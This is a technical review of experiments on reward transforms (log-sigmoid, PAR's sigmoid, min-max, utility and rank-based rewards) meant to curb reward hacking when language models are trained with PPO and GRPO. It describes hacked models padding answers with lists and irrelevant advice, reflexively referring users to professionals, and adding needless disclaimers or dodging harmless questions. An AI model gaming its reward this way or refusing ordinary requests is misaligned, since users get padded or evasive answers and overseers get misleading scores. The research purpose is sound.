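The log-sigmoid is the most targeted remedy for saturation on weak answers. In the earlier example with centred scores of −5 and −3, the reward gap is 1.96 with the log-sigmoid and 0.041 with the sigmoid, while both transforms discount high scores by almost the same amount. An engineer could set a floor to limit the log-sigmoid's large penalties for very low scores, but responses below the floor would then get no signal.

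These changes to the slope make little difference under GRPO if the scores in a group are close together. To keep giving good answers less weight, an engineer would have to omit the division by the group's standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, or skip groups in which every answer is well above the reference. Without the division, the choice of transform matters again. Under the sigmoid, the standard deviation of the advantages is 0.003 for both the weak and the good answers in the first GRPO table. Under the log-sigmoid, it is 0.22 for the weak answers and 0.003 for the good ones, so the model can still learn from its weak answers while largely ignoring small differences between its good ones.

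## What did the experiments with the log-sigmoid find?

Wang and colleagues compared the log-sigmoid with the raw score by training small models for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The log-sigmoid did better on both tasks at every tested distance from the starting model. The comparison is well designed, but language models did all the judging, and a later test by another team had the opposite result.

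### Twenty-eight models and two judges

The data are conversations between people and an AI assistant, collected by Anthropic. Each conversation ends with two alternative replies from a 52-billion-parameter model, and a label marks the one that a person found more helpful or less harmful. Wang and colleagues used about 44,000 pairs for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They trained a reward model on half of each set and took prompts for reinforcement learning from the other half.

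Both reward models started from T5-base, a Google language model with 220 million parameters. The model trained with PPO was PaLM-2-XXS, a small version of Google's PaLM 2 that could already follow instructions. Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on the preferred replies from the helpfulness data and used the result as the starting model for both tasks. They then ran PPO for 20,000 steps, which they found was enough for every run to converge. For each type of reward, they tried eight KL weights on helpfulness and six on harmlessness, so the main comparison covers 28 trained models.

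Since the trained models could exploit the T5-base reward model, its scores couldn't settle which were better. Wang and colleagues used two other judges.

The first was another reward model, trained on the same preference data but starting from T5-XXL, a much larger model in the same family. Training did not optimise against its scores, so they could reveal tricks that worked only on the smaller reward model. A response won on helpfulness if T5-XXL scored it above the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses to that prompt, and on harmlessness if it scored above the 95th. The starting model therefore wins about 15% of the time on helpfulness and 5% on harmlessness. Wang and colleagues chose high percentiles to make differences between methods visible, and report that other percentiles gave consistent results.

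The second judge was a medium-sized PaLM 2 model, which had not been trained on the preference labels. It read a prompt with one response from the trained model and one from the starting model, and picked the more helpful or harmless one. Language models often favour a response because of its position, so Wang and colleagues presented each pair in both orders, collected eight verdicts per order and took the majority.

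### Why compare at equal KL divergence?

At the same β, a model trained on the log-sigmoid stays closer to the starting model than one trained on the raw score. If it also showed less reward hacking, that might only be because it had changed less, in which case increasing β with raw scores could give the same benefit.

Wang and colleagues instead plotted each model's win rate against its KL divergence from the starting model, with one curve for the raw score and one for the log-sigmoid. The reward with the higher curve gains more quality for the same amount of drift. An engineer may care more about which reward produces the best model, whatever its KL divergence. The plot also shows this within the range tested if one curve is higher everywhere, because its peak is then higher too.

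KL divergence is still a crude measure of drift. It averages over prompts, and a model whose style has changed harmlessly can have the same KL divergence as one that has started to produce nonsense.

### Higher win rates and a narrower spread of scores

The log-sigmoid gave higher win rates than the raw score at every KL level, for both tasks and under both judges. Wang and colleagues plotted the win rates without a table of values, so the direction of the result is clearer than its exact size.

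They also compared the distributions of T5-base scores for pairs of models with about the same KL divergence (around 18 for helpfulness and 7 for harmlessness). The log-sigmoid models wrote fewer responses with very high or very low scores than the raw-score models did, and the same was true at other KL levels. Wang and colleagues interpret the drop in high scores as less reward hacking and the drop in low scores as less underfitting, meaning that training left fewer prompts unimproved.

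The second interpretation is fairly safe, but the first needs more support. Training with a function that flattens at the top should produce fewer very high scores whether or not those scores reflect real quality, so the narrower spread mainly confirms that training followed the new incentives.

A comparison in their appendix is more informative about hacking. They sorted responses into 20 bins by T5-base score and checked how T5-XXL scored the responses in each bin. If a model has learned to exploit quirks of T5-base, the smaller reward model, T5-XXL should score its top responses lower than T5-base does. This happened with the raw score. The log-sigmoid reduced the problem, most clearly among the highest-scoring responses, where its slope is lowest.

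### Lists and referrals

Reward hacking is often a shortcut, a habit that raises the score on many prompts without improving the answers. Wang and colleagues measured one such shortcut for each task.

For helpfulness, the shortcut was formatting answers as lists, which earlier research had already observed in models trained on raw scores. The researchers had to find the shortcut for harmlessness themselves. As KL divergence grew, the model trained on raw scores began to give similar answers to very different questions. They took its responses at a KL divergence of about 14 and grouped them by topic with an automatic method. The dominant theme was "you should talk to" some kind of professional. They then picked out the words for professions from the theme's 50 most frequent words (therapist, professional, doctor, psychologist, counselor, lawyer and police) and counted the responses that contained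 any of them.

Both shortcuts were common in models trained on the raw score and much less common in models trained on the log-sigmoid. This is probably the most concrete evidence in the paper, because a reader can see what the model was doing wrong without trusting a judge's score.

The counts are only rough measures of hacking, though, because they include good answers as well as bad ones. A packing checklist should be a list, and an answer to someone who describes chest pain should recommend seeing a doctor. The best rate therefore isn't zero.

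The search for the harmlessness shortcut was also one-sided. Wang and colleagues looked for a dominant theme in the responses of a model trained on raw scores, then checked how often that theme appeared in the responses of both kinds of model. A model trained on the log-sigmoid could have developed a different habit, such as changing the subject, and a count of professions would miss it. Running the same topic analysis on that model's responses would have been a fairer test.

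Wang and colleagues also trained models for helpfulness and harmlessness together. The sum of the two log-sigmoids did better than the best weighted sum of raw scores, especially at high KL divergence, where the models trained on raw scores got worse. The log-sigmoid sum also did better in best-of-n sampling. Wang and colleagues attribute that gain mainly to the way the log-sigmoid combines rewards, since best-of-n responses stay too close to the starting model for much reward hacking.

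### How independent are the judges?

T5-XXL can catch errors that only T5-base makes, but not errors that both models learned from the same data. Suppose the people who labelled the harmlessness data liked any reply that recommended a professional, even when the question was trivial. Both reward models would learn to reward such replies, and T5-XXL would count them as wins.

The definition of a win also favors the log-sigmoid. A response wins if it scores above the 85th percentile, and a wider margin doesn't count for more. On helpfulness, the log-sigmoid rewards almost the same thing, because its reference score is the 85th percentile of the starting model's T5-base scores. Training on raw scores may do more to improve answers that are already above the threshold, but this measure doesn't count those improvements even if they are real.

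The PaLM 2 judge helps with both problems. It wasn't trained on the labels, and it compares each response with an ordinary one from the starting model, not with a high percentile. It also favoured the log-sigmoid, so the result probably doesn't come only from T5-XXL's errors or the choice of bar. But the judge and the trained model are both versions of PaLM 2, so they may make some of the same errors. Wang and colleagues didn't have people rate the responses, so we have no direct evidence that users would notice the difference.

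The size of the reward model is another limitation. A reward model with 220 million parameters probably makes more mistakes than a larger one, which leaves more for a transform to fix. The experiments date from 2023 and early 2024, and the gain could be smaller with the larger reward models and stronger starting models that developers have used since.

### A conflicting result on the same conversations

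Other teams seem to have rarely tested the log-sigmoid directly. Fu and colleagues compared it with other reward transforms, and it did less well than in the original paper. In the experiments by Zhang and Ranganath described earlier, training on the log-sigmoid made the model worse than it was before training. This result is a more serious challenge because those experiments also used Anthropic's conversations.

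Zhang and Ranganath compared the rewards at the same KL weights, which puts the log-sigmoid at a disadvantage if its model stays closer to the starting model. That can't fully explain the log-sigmoid's results, because a model that had hardly changed would still win about half of its comparisons with the starting model.

Their randomly sampled reference response may matter more. The two teams also trained different models and got their preference labels from different sources. Nobody has varied these choices one at a time, so we can conclude only that the log-sigmoid's advantage doesn't always carry over to a new setup, even with the same conversations.

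### A transform borrowed from economics

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, tested a different curve with a similar purpose. Economists often assume that each extra unit of a good is worth less to someone who already has plenty, and a great deal to someone who has almost none. Maura-Rivero and colleagues applied this idea to reward model scores. With the settings they chose, the transformed reward is

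u = log(1 + r) if r > 0, and u = 2r if r ≤ 0.

Like the log-sigmoid, this curve is steep at low scores and flatter at high ones, but it flattens much more slowly. At a score of 4 its slope is 0.2, while the log-sigmoid's slope is 0.018 four points above the reference. It has no upper limit, and its threshold is zero for every prompt, so it uses no reference response.

They trained Gemma 2B on the Anthropic conversations with the sum of a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, and transformed only the harmlessness score. They trained a comparison model on the sum of the raw scores. When a user asked for hot dog toppings other than ketchup and mustard, the comparison model suggested none, wished the user a great day and said it was an AI language model and not a doctor. The model trained with the transform suggested onions and garlic powder. Disclaimers like this resemble the referrals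 that Wang and colleagues counted, which suggests that reward models trained on these data tend to overrate this kind of caution.

The table gives the results for the full transform and for two versions that each have one part removed. A larger Gemma model compared the model trained with each version to the model trained on raw scores, and the win rates exclude ties.

| Transform of the harmlessness score | Harmlessness wins | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness wins | Helpfulness ties |
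|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full: 2r below zero, log(1 + r) above | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
| No extra penalty: r below, log(1 + r) above | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |
| No flattening: 2r below, r above | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |

The 75% excludes ties, which were more than half of the comparisons, so it makes the full transform's advantage look larger than it is. Across all prompts, the full transform won on about 34% and lost on 11%.

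Removing the flattening of high scores made the model slightly less harmless and more helpful, and the average of the two win rates barely changed (63.5% with flattening and 62.5% without). In this experiment, the benefit seems to come from punishing harmful responses more heavily rather than from flattening high scores. This is some evidence against the claim that saturation is what prevents reward hacking.

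The version without the extra penalty is closest in shape to the log-sigmoid, whose slope also approaches 1 at low scores. That version had by far the worst result on helpfulness, because the model kept evading questions. This is hard to explain, since reducing high harmlessness scores should leave the model freer to be helpful. Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to the settings, so this result may be due more to unstable training than to the shape of the curve. They also searched for the best settings of their transform on validation data and used the same KL weight throughout, so their comparison is less controlled than Wang and colleagues'.

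### Replacing the score with a rank

In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested a closely related reward on larger models, though not the log-sigmoid itself. For each prompt, they sampled 100 responses from the starting model and set the training reward to the share of these that a new response outscored, counting ties as half. This is PAR's average with each sigmoid replaced by a simple win or loss, so it also lies between 0 and 1 and compares each response with the starting model's own.

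They trained a PaLM-2 S model with PPO and, like Wang and colleagues, compared methods by win rate at a given KL divergence. The rank-based reward did better than the raw score on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. On Reddit summaries it did about as well as the best other method. Their judge was a larger PaLM 2 reward model trained on the same datasets, so it has the same weakness as T5-XXL. It agreed with human preferences on about 77% of pairs, which they note is comparable to how often human raters agree with each other on these tasks.

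This result supports the general idea of a bounded reward relative to the starting model, but the evidence isn't fully independent. Nagpal co-wrote all three papers (Wang et al., Maura-Rivero et al. and Balashankar et al.), and all three rely on the Anthropic data.

Balashankar and colleagues also compared using the rank as the reward with using its logarithm. They considered an attacker who asks the same question several times and keeps the worst answer, and calculated how often the trained model's worst answer beats the starting model's. Their formulas assume that the reward model is always right and that no two responses tie. At a KL divergence of 0.64, the rank and its logarithm both give an ordinary win rate of about 80%. With four attempts per question, the trained model's worst answer wins 92% of the time with the rank and 95% with the logarithm, because the logarithm puts more weight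 on improving the weakest responses.

Harmlessness models did better still when trained on a curve that saturates even more sharply, −e^(−10F), where F is the rank-based reward. The curve's slope falls from 10 for the worst responses to 0.07 for a typical one. Against repeated attempts, these models had win rates up to 5% higher than the best competing method.

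## What did the experiments with the sigmoid find?

The sigmoid transform stopped PPO from ruining several small models, and in the main comparison it produced the best model at the end of training. But its final model was no better than the best intermediate checkpoint from training on raw scores, and the transform helped much less with GRPO.

These results come from Fu and colleagues, who have revised their paper several times, most recently after January 2026. Earlier versions tested two base models, Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B, almost entirely with PPO. The current version keeps the Gemma2-2B study and adds a second one with four base models and four training algorithms. It also includes a small check by human judges, whereas an earlier version used only a language model as the judge. The added results are less favourable to PAR than the original ones.

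### Seven rivals on one small model

The first study used UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts, each with several responses that GPT-4 rated for quality. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma2-2B on the preferred responses for two epochs to get the starting model, and trained a reward model from the same base. They then ran PPO for one epoch on about 33,000 prompts, with β = 0.005.

The experiments used settings tuned to keep the reward model score rising throughout training. This is a good way to test which methods still work under heavy optimisation, but it is less useful for comparing each method at its best, because an engineer who saw a model deteriorating would normally strengthen the KL penalty or stop training earlier.

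PAR had seven rivals. Three of them change the reward model itself:

- WARM averages the weights of several reward models, in this case five trained with different learning rates and random seeds.
- ODIN gives the reward model a separate output for length, so that the output used in training reflects only quality.
- Reg penalises large scores while the reward model is learning.

The other four keep the ordinary reward model and change its score. Mean-std subtracts a running average and divides by a running standard deviation. Clip limits the score to within one running standard deviation of the average. Min-max rescales the score to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values seen so far. Log-sigmoid uses the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores as its reference.

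All the runs also penalised length, subtracting 0.01 points from the score for each token beyond 300.

The final models answered prompts from two public benchmarks, and DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, judged the answers. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts, and the judge compares two models' answers to each one. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for judges' tendency to prefer longer answers. The final models were compared with the starting model, so their win rates aren't comparable with those on the public leaderboard, which uses a much stronger opponent. MT-Bench has 80 two-part conversations, which the judge scores out of 10.

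| Training reward | Win rate, length-controlled | Win rate, uncorrected | Length relative to starting model | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.00% | 50.00% | 1.0 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.10% | 0.37% | 2.2 | 1.93 |
| ODIN | 0.00% | 0.00% | 4.1 | 1.36 |
| Reg | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.1 | 1.45 |
| Mean-std | 0.03% | 0.12% | 3.5 | 1.51 |
| Clip | 0.00% | 0.00% | 3.4 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.56% | 53.79% | 1.7 | 4.82 |
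| WARM | 60.67% | 63.17% | 1.2 | 4.73 |
| Min-max | 66.98% | 70.93% | 1.3 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.81% | 75.37% | 1.3 | 5.06 |

Five of the nine trained models were unusable after one epoch. The model trained on raw scores beat the starting model on about three of the 805 prompts. ODIN is meant to stop a model from raising its score by writing longer answers, but the model trained with it wrote the longest answers.

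No plausible error in the judge could explain the gap between PAR and the raw score, but PAR's lead over min-max is much less certain. With 805 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which doesn't include the variation from retraining with a different random seed. In the abstract listed for ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, Fu and colleagues claim that PAR's win rate is at least five percentage points higher than those of competing approaches. In the table, however, its lead over min-max is 3.8 points with the length correction and 4.4 without it.

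Min-max performed closest to PAR, even though it is a linear transform that doesn't discount high scores and uses no reference response.

The exact shape of the curve seems to matter little. Fu and colleagues also trained Gemma2-2B with the hyperbolic tangent, two steeper sigmoids, and a fifth-degree polynomial fitted to the sigmoid. All four performed about as well as PAR when applied to the centred score. Only the plain sigmoid equals the reward model's predicted probability of winning, so the method's success doesn't appear to depend on that interpretation.

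### Longer training and better stopping

One epoch may be too short to show whether a method prevents reward hacking or only delays it. Fu and colleagues therefore trained the three strongest methods for two epochs, so that each prompt was used twice. The win rates of WARM and min-max declined, while PAR's stayed steady and was the highest of the three.

This is better evidence for PAR than its small lead after one epoch, because the gap grew as the pressure on the reward model increased. But it comes from only one model and one dataset. In an earlier version of the paper, PAR eventually failed in a run on Llama3-8B with the helpfulness part of Anthropic's conversations. The win rate stayed above 60% from step 10,000 to step 30,000, but the run showed signs of reward hacking towards the end of the epoch. Fu and colleagues suggest that this was related to how quickly the sigmoid approaches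 its upper limit.

In the Gemma2-2B runs, the models trained on the raw score, mean-std, clip and the log-sigmoid all began to deteriorate from reward hacking once their average reward model score on the test prompts reached roughly 6. The models trained with PAR and min-max did not exceed that score during the first epoch. So PAR seems to succeed by keeping the model in the range where scores still track quality, rather than by making high scores more trustworthy.

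An engineer can also stay in that range by stopping training early. Fu and colleagues saved ten checkpoints of each model during the epoch. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported benchmark results for the checkpoint that won most often on the test set.

| Training reward | Best checkpoint | After one epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 70.48% | 0.10% |
| ODIN | 68.96% | 0.00% |
| Reg | 69.44% | 0.00% |
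| Mean-std | 69.88% | 0.03% |
| Clip | 70.55% | 0.00% |
| Log-sigmoid | 72.24% | 47.56% |
| WARM | 70.03% | 60.67% |
| Min-max | 68.95% | 66.98% |

(Both columns give the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval.)

At some point, training on the raw score therefore produced a model about as good as PAR's final one, which had a win rate of 70.81%. All the methods reached a similar peak but differed in how far they had fallen from it by the end of training. Fu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that PAR mitigates reward hacking but doesn't improve the best checkpoint.

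The practical value of PAR then depends on how hard it is to find that checkpoint. Here, finding it required a judge that played no part in training, DeepSeek-V3. The judge gave about 5,000 verdicts for each method, covering 256 test prompts, ten checkpoints and two orders of presentation, which is a small workload for a model of this size. An engineer who can run such checks could train on raw scores and stop at the best checkpoint. PAR is more useful when no good outside judge exists, or when training has to continue for another reason, such as some kinds of prompt improving more slowly than others.

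### Other models and algorithms

In the second study, Fu and colleagues compared PPO, GRPO, DPO and A2C (advantage actor-critic) using Anthropic's conversations and four base models, including Gemma2-9B, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B-Base. A2C is older and simpler than PPO. Both train a critic, but A2C doesn't limit how far one batch can shift a token's probability.

PAR succeeded most clearly with PPO, where training on raw scores collapsed for both Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B but training with PAR did not. This extends the first study's main result to models about four times as large.

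An earlier version of the paper gives an example of this kind of failure from Llama3-8B trained on raw scores. A user asks for salty things to put in oatmeal. The model lists salt, pepper and tomatoes, then berries and maple syrup, and then advises the user to sleep eight hours, eat less red meat, get fresh air and avoid smoking. It ends with "Take a deep breath and take a journey! Make your oatmeal a treat!" Each piece of advice might score well in some other conversation, and the model seems to have learned to include as many as it can.

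On Qwen3-4B-Base, PAR made little difference. Under GRPO, the model trained on raw scores had a win rate of 84%, against 81% for PAR. With 256 test prompts, the standard error of that gap would be about three points, so the two are best treated as tied. If training on raw scores doesn't lead to hacking, a transform has no hacking to prevent. The Qwen result suggests that using one anyway does little harm, though this is only one model.

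PAR didn't prevent hacking when Llama3.1-8B was trained with GRPO, though its win rate was still higher than the raw score's (62% against 52%). With PPO, PAR had prevented hacking on the same base model. GRPO probably weakens PAR because it divides by the standard deviation, which restores most of the differences that saturation removes.

The first study had found a similar result. When Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B on UltraFeedback with GRPO, PAR was only slightly better than the raw score, and only near the end of training. As they had predicted, min-max made no visible difference, because it is a linear rescaling, which GRPO cancels completely. The sigmoid isn't linear, so GRPO cancels only part of its effect.

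DPO, which has no reward model score to transform, beat PAR in some of the comparisons. This result fits poorly with Azar and colleagues' argument against unbounded functions, which applies most strongly to DPO. DPO may have done well because it learns from a fixed set of responses. It doesn't search for new text that a reward model overrates, so it avoids the failure that PAR is designed to prevent.

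In online DPO, the model writes two responses to each prompt, the reward model picks the winner, and the model trains on that pair. Fu and colleagues point out that neither PAR nor any other increasing transform would affect this procedure, because only the order of the two scores matters.

The second study therefore narrows the claim that PAR prevents reward hacking. PAR prevented it with PPO on models that would otherwise have collapsed, but gave partial protection at best with GRPO. A simpler method sometimes does better, so preventing collapse isn't enough by itself to recommend PAR.

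### A check by two of the authors

DeepSeek-V3 was the judge for almost all of the win rates in both studies. For each test prompt, it compared the trained model's response with the starting model's, in both orders, on clarity, accuracy, ethics, depth and structure. In each order, a response got one point for a win and half a point for a tie, and the response with more points in total won the prompt. Its instructions were not to decide on length alone.

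In the current version of the paper, two of the authors also judged 200 examples and report a kappa of 0.527. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, and researchers usually call a value near 0.5 moderate. If each verdict were a choice between two equally common options, 0.527 would mean agreement on about 76% of examples.

This is enough to support the largest differences, since a person doesn't need fine judgement to prefer an ordinary answer to a string of disconnected technical words. It gives less support to differences of a few points, such as those between PAR and min-max or between the two Qwen models, because a moderately reliable judge with a small systematic preference could produce them. The two judges also had a stake in how the method performed, so independent raters would be more convincing.

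### Did the log-sigmoid fail?

Fu and colleagues list the log-sigmoid among the methods that fail to prevent reward hacking, because the reward model score kept rising while the win rate fell. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that it reduced hacking and beat the raw score at every KL divergence they tested.

The log-sigmoid did better on the benchmarks than that verdict suggests. After one epoch, the model trained with it won 47.56% of comparisons with the starting model, while the model trained on raw scores won 0.10%. The log-sigmoid model's MT-Bench score was above the starting model's and close to the min-max model's. It also had the highest peak of the methods in the second table, at 72.24%, though that lead is within the noise.

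The log-sigmoid model improved, then lost about 25 points from its peak, while the raw-score model lost 70. In both papers, the log-sigmoid did better than the raw score. But it didn't hold its gains in Fu and colleagues' experiments, and this needs explaining because Wang and colleagues trained for much longer without seeing a similar decline. Each of Wang and colleagues' models generated nearly 20 times as many responses during training as a model did in one epoch of the Gemma2-2B study.

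A weak KL penalty is one possible cause. Fu and colleagues used β = 0.005 for every method, while Wang and colleagues used about 0.02 to 0.14 for the log-sigmoid on helpfulness and mostly larger values for raw scores. Fu and colleagues therefore tested both rewards with a penalty well below the range that Wang and colleagues explored, which lets a model move much further from its starting point.

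The log-sigmoid's more demanding reference is another candidate, because it delays the point at which the curve flattens.

An invented example shows how much each of these could matter. Suppose the starting model's scores on a prompt are Gaussian with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, which puts the 85th percentile at about 3.1, and suppose hacking begins at a score of 6. The table gives the factor by which the optimum multiplies the odds of a response that scores 7 over one that scores 6.

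| Training reward | Reference | β | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 85th percentile | 0.005 | about 690 |
| Log-sigmoid | 85th percentile | 0.02 | 5 |
| Log-sigmoid | 85th percentile | 0.14 | 1.3 |
| Log-sigmoid | average score | 0.005 | 2.3 |
| Sigmoid (PAR) | many samples | 0.005 | about 37 |

With Fu and colleagues' settings, the log-sigmoid still pushes hard towards scores beyond the point where hacking begins, and much harder than PAR does. Raising β to the lowest value in Wang and colleagues' experiments removes most of that pressure. So does lowering the reference to the average score, which would leave the log-sigmoid flatter than PAR at this point. (PAR's factor is higher because some of its sampled references score well, so a response can still gain by beating them.)

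Only the KL weight, β, can help explain the difference between the two papers, because both used the 85th percentile as the reference. The reference can help explain the difference between the log-sigmoid and PAR within the Gemma2-2B study, where β was the same for both. Fu and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty helped when they trained on raw scores, which fits the explanation based on β, but they don't report a log-sigmoid run with a larger β or a lower reference.

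The third candidate is the log-sigmoid's steep slope below the reference. In the same example, a typical response from the starting model scores 1, about two points below the 85th percentile. The log-sigmoid's slope there is 0.89, while PAR's average slope is 0.15. With the same β, the log-sigmoid at first pushes the model away from its starting point about six times as hard, so the model may reach the unreliable scores sooner.

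The results with other curves count somewhat against this explanation. The hyperbolic tangent is four times as steep as the sigmoid at zero, and about 2.4 times as steep on average in this example, but it performed about as well as PAR. A steeper start therefore isn't necessarily harmful if the curve flattens soon enough. The log-sigmoid also has no lower limit, unlike the other two curves, so a few very bad responses can dominate a batch. None of the comparisons separates this effect from that of the slope.

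In Zhang and Ranganath's experiments, the log-sigmoid did worse than the sigmoid on Anthropic's conversations at every β, even with a randomly sampled reference. This suggests that the KL weight and the reference aren't the whole explanation. But the steep slope probably isn't always a disadvantage, since the log-sigmoid did slightly better than the sigmoid on the OpenAssistant data.

The discount factor, γ, is a smaller complication. It shrinks a reward according to how many tokens later it arrives. An earlier version of Fu and colleagues' paper gives γ as 1 and the current version gives 0.999, although both report the same benchmark results after one epoch. If γ was 0.999, discounting favored longer responses under the log-sigmoid and shorter ones under the sigmoid. The log-sigmoid reward is always negative, so delaying it makes the penalty smaller. Seen from the first token, a reward of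 −2 is worth −1.64 after 200 tokens and −1.48 after 300. Delaying the sigmoid reward makes a gain smaller, because that reward is always positive.

This would be consistent with the log-sigmoid model's longer answers, which were 1.7 times as long as the starting model's, compared with 1.3 times for PAR. The effect is probably minor because the explicit length penalty usually outweighs it once a response exceeds 300 tokens.

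The principles that Fu and colleagues draw from their experiments don't settle whether the reward needs a lower bound either. In the ICML abstract, they say the reward should have an upper bound and should grow quickly at first, then converge gradually. The log-sigmoid satisfies both principles. In an earlier arXiv version, they say the reward should be bounded, which would rule out the log-sigmoid's unlimited penalties. They also say there that it should depend on the centred score, which the log-sigmoid already does. The lower bound is therefore an important difference between the two versions, but no run tested it on its own.

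Training the log-sigmoid in the Gemma2-2B setup with β between 0.02 and 0.14 would show whether the weak penalty caused the decline. A second set of runs at β = 0.005, with PAR's sampled references in place of the 85th percentile, would test the effect of the reference. If the decline still occurred in both, the most likely causes would be the log-sigmoid's steep slope and unlimited penalties below the reference. Until someone runs these comparisons, the low final win rate is evidence against the log-sigmoid only when it is combined with a weak KL penalty and a high reference.

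## Is the gain due to the curve, to a smaller reward or to a steadier critic?

PAR changes three things at once. It flattens the reward at high scores, which is its intended effect. It also shrinks the reward where the curve is nearly straight, so the KL penalty has more influence. And it keeps the reward between 0 and 1, which may make the critic's targets easier to predict. Any of these could explain why models trained on raw scores deteriorated under PPO while models trained with PAR did not. The answer matters because an engineer can strengthen the KL penalty or rescale the critic's targets without generating reference responses.

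### How much is just a stronger KL penalty?

Close to z = 0, the sigmoid is almost a straight line, σ(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/4. Putting this into the training objective gives

E[1/2 + z/4] − β · KL = 1/2 + ¼ · (E[z] − 4β · KL).

The constant and the factor of ¼ don't affect which model is best. Early training on the sigmoid therefore has the same target as training on the raw score with four times the KL weight. The log-sigmoid has a slope of 1/2 at zero, so its multiplier is two. PPO normalises advantages within each batch, which also cancels the factor of ¼ in the updates, so only the balance between reward and penalty changes.

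The equivalent KL weight at any point on the curve is β divided by the slope, so it grows as the curve flattens at higher scores. With β = 0.005, PAR behaves like the raw score with a KL weight of 0.02 at z = 0, 0.05 at z = 2 and 0.11 at z = 3.

Fu and colleagues tested raw scores with KL weights in almost the same range. When they raised the weight β from 0.01 to 0.1, the reward model score fell and the win rate rose, so raising β alone can provide at least part of PAR's benefit. Their comparison of PAR with other methods can't show how large that part is, because every method used β = 0.005. The weakest KL penalty that Wang and colleagues used with raw scores on helpfulness was about 18 times as strong, so PAR was compared mainly with raw-score training under a very weak penalty.

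The results for the linear methods fit this explanation well. Mean-std collapsed, while min-max finished close to PAR without any curve. Min-max always shrinks differences between scores more than mean-std does, because the range of a set of scores is larger than its standard deviation. As a hypothetical example, if the scores seen so far run from −4 to 8 with a standard deviation of 2, mean-std divides every difference by 2, which is equivalent to a KL weight of 0.01, and min-max divides it by 12, which is equivalent to a KL weight of 0.06.

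Fu and colleagues tested a reward ceiling, replacing the raw score with min(r, 5), for example, and found that lowering the ceiling also reduced hacking. A ceiling doesn't shrink reward differences below it, so it doesn't strengthen the KL penalty for ordinary responses. It removes only the incentive to score above the ceiling, which is the effect the curve is supposed to have.

### What the log-sigmoid sweep rules out

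A smaller reward can't explain why Wang and colleagues' log-sigmoid models had higher win rates than models trained on raw scores at every KL divergence. If the transform only shrank the reward, changing β could reproduce its effect, and both sets of models would have the same win rate at each KL divergence.

Their settings suggest the same conclusion. They report each KL weight β as α = β/(1 + β), so β = α/(1 − α). On helpfulness, α ranged from 0.081 to 0.222 for the raw score and from 0.020 to 0.123 for the log-sigmoid. The table converts the lowest and highest α in each range to β.

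| Task and penalty | β, raw score | β, log-sigmoid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, weakest | 0.088 | 0.020 | 4.3 |
| Helpfulness, strongest | 0.285 | 0.140 | 2.0 |
| Harmlessness, weakest | 0.203 | 0.033 | 6.2 |
| Harmlessness, strongest | 0.471 | 0.285 | 1.6 |

Wang and colleagues chose the weights so that the two sets of models would end up at similar KL divergences. They used a rule of thumb to predict each run's final divergence, so the pairs match only roughly. The ratio grows as the penalty weakens and the models drift further, as one would expect if more of their responses were reaching the flat part of the curve. If the transform only rescaled the reward, the ratio would be the same in every row.

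This evidence applies to the log-sigmoid. Nobody seems to have run the same sweep for PAR, so a better-tuned β might still account for most of its lead over the raw score.

### Steeper curves that do equally well

The hyperbolic tangent and the steeper sigmoids, which did about as well as PAR, help fill this gap because their slopes at z = 0 differ. The table gives the KL weight that would have the same effect on raw scores near z = 0, again with β = 0.005.

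| Training reward | Slope at z = 0 | Equivalent KL weight at z = 0 | Slope at z = 2 | Slope at z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1 | 0.005 | 1 | 1 |
| σ(z), as in PAR | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.105 | 0.018 |
| σ(2z) | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.035 | 0.0007 |
| σ(3z) | 0.75 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.00002 |
| tanh(z) | 1 | 0.005 | 0.071 | 0.001 |

The hyperbolic tangent is the most informative row. Near zero it is equal to the raw centred score, so it gives no extra weight to the KL penalty there. Yet training with it held up, while training on the raw score ended in collapse. What the saturating curves have in common is that they are nearly flat by z = 4, and their initial slopes, which differ by a factor of four, made little visible difference. (The fifth-degree polynomial that also matched PAR can't be bounded, so it can only have resembled the sigmoid over a limited range of scores.)

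This is fairly good evidence that flattening has a benefit that initial shrinkage doesn't. The second epoch of training adds to this evidence because min-max declined and PAR did not, even though min-max probably strengthened the KL penalty at least as much for typical scores. But all the curves in the table except the raw score also have a small range, so they would all help a critic that struggles with large rewards.

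### Where the predictions stop being reliable

The argument for flattening depends on high scores being less trustworthy than low ones. Fu and colleagues tested this by comparing the reward model's predicted win probability with the win rate as judged by DeepSeek-V3. The two rose together until the prediction reached about 0.8. Beyond that, higher predictions no longer corresponded to higher win rates, and in the January 2026 version of the paper they describe a sudden fall. Models trained with PAR mostly avoided this region, and the reward model's predictions for them stayed closer to DeepSeek-V3's verdicts.

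However, the sigmoid does little to mark the boundary of the unreliable region. Its slope is still 64% of the maximum at a predicted win probability of 0.8, and it falls to half the maximum only at about 0.85 and to a tenth at about 0.97. PAR therefore slows the push into that region but doesn't stop it, which may be why Fu and colleagues claim only that PAR delays hacking and gives engineers more time to stop training.

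A steeper curve would weaken the incentive to raise the reward score sooner. The slope of σ(3z) has already fallen to 6% of its maximum when the reward model predicts a win probability of 0.8. If reaching scores that high were the main cause of hacking, σ(3z) should have clearly beaten PAR, but the two did about equally well. One epoch may have been too short for a difference to appear.

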